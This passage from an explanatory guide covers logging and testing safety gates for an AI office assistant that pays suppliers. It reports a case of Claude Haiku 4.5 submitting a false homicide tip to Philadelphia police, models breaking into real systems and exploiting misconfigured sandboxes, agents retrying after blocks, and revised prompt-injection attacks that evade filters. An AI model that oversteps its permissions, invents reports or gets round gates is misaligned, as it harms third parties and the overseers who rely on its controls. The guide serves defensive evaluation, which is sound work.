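Replacing sensitive values in a log with digests doesn't always hide them. There are few enough plausible salaries, for example, that someone could compute the digest of each one and look for a match. Adding a long random value to the salary before computing the digest prevents this, as long as the log's readers can't see the random value.

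Deletion can also conflict with tamper evidence. Data protection law generally requires a company to delete personal data it no longer needs, but removing a record would break the chain. The company can instead store the personal data separately, with its random value, and put only the digest in the chain. When the retention period ends, it deletes the data and the random value. The chain still passes its checks, and the record still shows that the assistant opened a file at 09:12, but nobody can recover the contents or replay the session.

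How much to keep should depend on the action. The company would want to keep the full record of the payment to Northfield, with its supporting documents, until the deadline for disputing the bill has passed. For a search of the user's calendar, the time and the name of the tool are probably enough.

### The police tip that nobody noticed

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had assigned it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the website gave no description.

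Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't find the tip in its own test logs until September 28. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the company notified the police on October 7. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to report it. The police called the delay, which Bot Mutiny gives as two months, "unacceptable".

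Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police also had a record, which they found in the website's tip records after Anthropic told them about the submission. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them. This spared investigators a false lead, but it also meant that two organizations held evidence of the incident for more than two months without knowing about it.

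Searching the log for broken rules might not have caught the tip. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but did not ban other form submissions. An alert based on an action's effect would have been more reliable, because any form sent to an outside website is visible to other people and hard to take back, whether or not a rule mentions it.

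Reading logs on a large scale is difficult even for a company that knows what it is looking for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which models had broken into real systems during security tests. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but left out a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January. Anthropic discovered that set in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator.

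The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. At one minute per transcript, this review would have taken a person more than 75 years of full-time work.

Log reviews can also find weaknesses before they cause serious harm. Anthropic ran automated monitors over recent internal evaluations of unreleased models and found misconfigured sandbox settings that models had used, though none of these cases had led to a break-in elsewhere.

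The office assistant's log is small enough for the finance manager to handle, provided that reading it is part of her job. She could divide the work by urgency:

- **Immediately:** the harness alerts her to any change to the policy, any break in the chain and any request with no recorded effect.
- **Every week:** she matches the bank statement against the log in both directions.
- **Every month:** she picks some of the payments that the gate allowed automatically and compares each one with its invoice.

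The monthly check is the weakest at catching rare mistakes. If 2% of payments are wrong, a random sample of ten has only about an 18% chance of including one, and a sample of fifty about 64%. She would do better to check riskier payments, such as those to suppliers that have recently sent a credit note.

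## Testing a gate before relying on it

The company using the office assistant now has payment rules, an approval screen and a log. Before letting the assistant pay suppliers unattended, the company needs to find out how often the gate would let a bad payment through and how much legitimate work it would block.

### What to measure together

A test should report five measurements for the same gate at the same settings:

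| Measurement | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Miss rate | Dangerous actions allowed, divided by all dangerous actions proposed |
| False-block rate | Acceptable actions refused, divided by all acceptable actions proposed |
| Task completion | Share of tasks finished correctly with the gate on, next to the share with it off |
| Approvals | Requests to a person for each completed task |
| Delay | Time added to each call and to each whole task |

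A gate can do well on one of these measures by failing another. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that a gate that rejects everything has a miss rate of zero and is worthless. One that accepts everything has a false-block rate of zero and is worse, because people will believe the work has passed a check. In *SkillGate* (2026), a comparison of detectors of malicious add-ons for coding agents, one detector wrongly flagged only 0.73% of 1,500 harmless files because it seldom flagged anything.

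The same problem appears in the full results of Kim and colleagues' test of FLOWSH with nobody available to approve anything:

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Everyday tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 100% | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox | 7.7% | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 0% | 47.1% | 2.2% |
| Simple labels | 0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |
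| FLOWSH | 0% | 58.8% | 61.8% |

Three of the defenses stopped every attack, but they differed in how many tasks the agent could still complete. With FLOWSH it completed 165 of 267 Terminal-Bench runs, and with the strict sandbox it completed 6. These columns don't include token use, which was 17% to 55% higher with FLOWSH than with the lax sandbox.

Completion rates can also mislead because some test tasks may be impossible with the gate on. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on Terminal-Bench under increasingly strict security policies. Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strictest policy. In five tasks, the benchmark's check required an incidental detail that the policy blocked, such as installing a program in one exact folder. Correcting one of these checks raised the success rate on that task from 0% to 80.6%. Before blaming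 the agent or the gate for a failure, a company should therefore confirm that a careful person could finish each test task with the gate on.

### When dangerous actions are rare

Error rates are hard to interpret without knowing how common dangerous actions are. Take 10,000 actions that reach a reviewer model, 10 of them dangerous, and apply the rates that Anthropic measured for Claude Code's reviewer in March, a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-block rate:

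| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| Allowed | 2 | 9,950 | 9,952 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only about one in six blocks is correct. Many companies would still accept 40 unnecessary blocks to stop 8 of the 10 dangerous actions. But people who see that many wrong blocks may start overriding blocks without reading them.

The proportion of blocks that are right depends on both the gate and the mix of actions. If 100 of the 10,000 actions are dangerous, about two blocks in three are right. In a test set that is half dangerous, more than 99% of blocks would be right. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 99% figure to a buyer whose dangerous actions are so rare that most blocks will be mistakes.

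Anthropic's fast filter alone would be stricter. On these 10,000 actions, it would stop about 9 dangerous ones instead of 8, but also block about 850 harmless ones instead of 40. If each wrong block costs £1 of somebody's time, stopping the extra dangerous action costs about £800. That is worth paying if it prevents the theft of £1,840, but far too much if it only saves a draft email.

Misses are much harder to find than wrong blocks. The two dangerous actions that ran are among the 9,952 that the gate allowed. Someone who checked 500 of those at random would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the two.

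### How little 52 cases settle

Anthropic's 52 cases leave the true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. That range comes from a standard formula, the Wilson interval, which gives the true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For an observed rate p in n cases, the range is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. A 17% miss rate in 52 cases is consistent with 9 misses, so p is 9/52 and n is 52. Between one and three of the ten dangerous actions in the example might therefore run. The false-block rate is far more certain, at roughly 0.3% to 0.5%, because Anthropic measured it on 10,000 ordinary calls.

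To estimate a 17% miss rate to within 3 percentage points, a company would need about 600 dangerous cases. To show that the rate is below 1%, it would need about 300 cases with no misses. These numbers assume that the cases are independent, and 300 rewordings of one attack would mostly measure how the gate handles that attack.

### The best trade-off the information allows

In this invented example, a gate can check only whether a payment goes to a new account. 90% of fraudulent payments do, and so do 5% of honest ones. Blocking every payment to a new account gives a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-block rate. To halve the misses without more information, the gate would also have to block a random half of payments to known accounts, which would raise the false-block rate to 52.5%.

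Ray, whose theorem on enforceable rules assumes exact tests, also analyzes gates that have to estimate. For given information and a given miss rate, there is a lowest false-block rate that any gate can achieve. The best gate calculates a likelihood ratio for each action and blocks the actions with the highest ratios first:

likelihood ratio = P(what the gate sees | dangerous) ÷ P(what the gate sees | harmless)

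A better model may come closer to the limit, but no prompt, model or combination of models can beat it while reading the same information. Changing the limit requires better information, such as a record that the account number came from an outside email.

Ray tested whether knowing an instruction's source helps a gate judge tool calls, using 123 pairs of calls. The two calls in each pair were identical, but one instruction came from the user and the other from a tool's output, which made the second call unauthorized. A gate given only the call can do no better than guess. When the judge models were also given the source, how much it helped depended on the model. One with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorized call as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 56.1%, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 50%, the same as guessing.

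The company also has to choose the score at which the gate blocks. In one method Ray examines, a judge model scores n known dangerous actions. For a target miss rate δ, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is (n + 1) × δ rounded down. If k is zero, the gate has to block everything, so the method needs at least 19 dangerous examples for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target.

Ray applied the method to 23 judge models using AgentDojo's 35 attack goals, with about half of the goals used to set the threshold. That was too few for a target of at most 5% missed attacks, so all 23 gates had to block everything. With a 10% target, the Gemma 2 9B gate missed about 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the harmless requests.

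This method's guarantee, like Sightline's limit on misses, doesn't cover attacks written to look unlike the examples. When Ray added one short misleading passage to the text, the miss rates of 8 of 11 judge models rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

### Blocking changes what the agent tries next

Running a gate over recorded sessions is safe and takes little effort, but the agent in those recordings never encountered the gate. Ray describes two systems with identical recordings and judge scores. After a block, the agent in one system stops, while the agent in the other proposes another dangerous action. The recordings don't show which kind of agent is in use. If the gate misses 17% of dangerous attempts and its errors are independent, an agent that makes five such attempts gets at least one through 61% of the time (1 − 0.83⁵).

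The remedy is to run the same tasks live in a test environment, with the gate on and off. Ray did this with a small open model as the agent, using 949 combinations of a user's task and a planted attack:

| | No gate | Light gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Users' tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The strict gate stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. On the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The light gate's smaller reduction in attacks could be due to chance.

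Ray then reran 389 of the combinations and compared the outcomes one by one. In this comparison, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. For the light gate, the counts were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to blocked agents taking a different path, which can lead them into a different attack. Some of these attacks may be ordinary variation, because even without a gate, the number of successful attacks on these combinations changed from 45 in the first run to 38 in the second. Repeating each condition several times would help separate the gate's effect from this variation.

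Davidovich and colleagues found that newer agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also keep going after a block. On the 82 tasks that remained possible, the strictest policy reduced success from 72.5% to 65.1%, while the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. Most of the extra failures came from running out of time or producing a wrong answer. Runs that hit the network restriction had an average of 10.5 refused connections.

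The effects of the restrictions varied widely between agents. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate across all 89 tasks fell by 18.3 percentage points, and its costs rose by 21%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its costs rose by 167%. A company should therefore test the gate with the agent it intends to use. The study measured only the drawbacks of the restrictions, not how much safer the restrictions made the agents.

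### AgentDojo and newer benchmarks

AgentDojo, released in 2024, is a common benchmark for defenses against prompt injection. It has 97 tasks and 629 security tests, according to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026). The tasks cover office work, Slack, travel and banking. Each test pairs an ordinary request with an attacker's goal and plants the attacker's instructions in something a tool returns. The benchmark checks the tool calls and the final state of the simulated environment to decide whether an attack succeeded (*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, 2026). *StepGuard* (2026) shows how to test a gate with AgentDojo by placing the gate just before each tool runs and measuring how many attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent completes.

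AgentDojo's standard attack is now too weak to test many models. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that it succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense. With that model, a gate that did nothing would appear to stop almost every attack. The benchmark's ordinary tasks are still useful for measuring how much legitimate work a gate blocks.

Other benchmarks cover different ground:

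- **AgentDyn** has longer, more open-ended tasks, such as shopping and managing code on GitHub, in which the agent sometimes needs to follow helpful instructions from outside. *AgentDyn* (2026) concedes that its attacks are relatively weak against the latest models. Its main purpose is to test whether defenses leave an agent usable.
- **DTap** offers more than fifty simulated environments, including imitations of Google Workspace, PayPal and Slack.
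- **WASP** tests agents that use websites, with 37 ordinary tasks and 84 attack combinations. According to *Heads of Security* (2026), the benchmark natively measures only whether an attack succeeds.
- **AgentHarm** gives the agent openly malicious requests, such as fraud, and checks whether it refuses.

All of these involve an attacker or a malicious user, so they are of little use for testing overreach. To test that, a company needs examples from its own logs of agents doing more than someone had asked for.

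### Why fixed attacks overstate safety

A filter can learn to recognize the wording of well-known attacks and still miss the same request in different words. A fixed test set won't reveal this, because its attacks never change, while real attackers can revise an attack that fails.

Ma and colleagues built a benchmark that revises its attacks over six rounds, based only on which attempts succeeded. On an agent running GPT-4o mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped every standard attack, but 28.0% of the revised attacks succeeded. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from zero to 4.6%. CaMeL, which checks where data came from instead of how it is worded, was the most effective of the ten defenses overall. On four of the five models, it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed.

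Attacks also succeed more often when the user's request is vague. Against GPT-4o mini with no defense, the standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the choice of action to an outside document, as in "do everything on my to-do list". Where the request named the action, the attack succeeded in at most 63.9% of cases. The office assistant's company should report results for vague requests separately, because a good overall average could hide poor results on them.

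Revised attacks don't give an upper limit on the miss rate either, since a more skilled attacker may do better. Against some of the weaker defenses, the standard attack worked better than the revised ones. A company should therefore test with both and plan for the higher miss rate.

### Authority the agent hasn't used

Watching an agent shows only what it tried to do. PocketOS's token allowed its holder to delete storage before any agent used it to do so, and a review of earlier sessions would probably not have revealed the danger.

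Zhou and Zhang recommend also testing which unauthorized effects remain possible, whether or not the agent has attempted them. They express the goal as a relation between two sets:

effects the controls allow ⊆ effects the policy permits

Leftover authority is anything the controls allow that the policy doesn't permit. For example, a policy may let an agent send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential that lets the agent send mail without limiting what it sends or to whom. The mail service can check that credential correctly and still deliver the wrong document to the wrong person.

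For the office assistant, the comparison might start like this:

| Access | What the policy permits | What else might be possible |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway's bank key | Paying suppliers, with approval where the rules require it | Adding a payee or raising the payment limit |
| Reading the company's drive | Opening files that the task needs | Opening the payroll file or an old list of passwords |
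| The mail account's key | Sending messages that pass the gate | Setting up automatic forwarding to an outside address |

Like the audit of routes around the gate, this test uses a test account and doesn't need an agent. Someone tries to cause each forbidden effect directly, with the same credentials and rules.

Some failures appear only under conditions that don't arise in normal runs. Zhou and Zhang suggest creating those conditions deliberately, for example by making a payment time out, letting two agents draw on the same limit at once, or withdrawing permission while an action is waiting. The results should distinguish attempted violations that the gate blocked, violations that took effect, and permitted actions that the gate wrongly refused.

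### An acceptance procedure

The company should write down its pass marks before it sees any results. It can then run the pre-deployment tests in this order:

1. **Probe the controls.** Davidovich and colleagues check before every run that forbidden operations fail, that attempts to bypass the restrictions fail, and that permitted operations still work. If a required check fails, the agent doesn't start.
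2. **Replay old sessions.** Yu and colleagues flag any rule that would have refused at least 90% of the calls to a particular tool in sessions that went well. Someone should also read a sample of the refusals by rules below that line.
3. **Try dangerous cases.** These should include real mistakes, standard attacks and revised attacks. The company should record the number of cases and the interval along with each rate.
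4. **Run whole tasks live in a test environment.** Each task should run several times with the gate and several times without it, using the model the company will deploy.
5. **Test for leftover authority.** Someone should try every forbidden effect with every credential.

The next step is a trial in which the new gate records its decisions but blocks nothing. The assistant's actions still take effect during this trial, so the finance manager should keep approving every payment. At fifty calls a week, a four-week trial covers only 200 calls. Even if the gate would have wrongly blocked none of them, the actual rate of wrongful blocks could be as high as about 1.5%. The live tests are also still needed to see how the assistant reacts to a block.

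The company can then switch the gate on with a low payment limit, perhaps £200, and raise the limit as evidence accumulates. Each week, someone should review the blocks, approvals, unfinished tasks and delays, alongside the regular log checks. The company should repeat the tests whenever it introduces a new model, tool or policy, because any of them can change the error rates.

The company should also decide in advance what would make it tighten the controls or withdraw the assistant's access. These thresholds are only illustrations:

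| What happens | What the company does |
|---|---|
| An unauthorized payment goes through | Suspends the payment tool until it has found the cause and tested a fix |
| Someone finds a route around the gate | Revokes the credential for that route and repeats the authority test |
| The assistant keeps trying variations of a refused payment | Stops the task and lowers the payment limit |
| The gate wrongly blocks more than 2% of calls in a month | Corrects the rule responsible and replays it, leaving the other rules in force |
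| The manager gets more than five approval requests a week | Looks for decisions that a fixed rule could make |
| The gate or its log stops working | Refuses all payments until both work again |

The finance manager should be able to suspend the assistant at once, without asking anyone. The assistant should regain access only after passing the relevant tests again.
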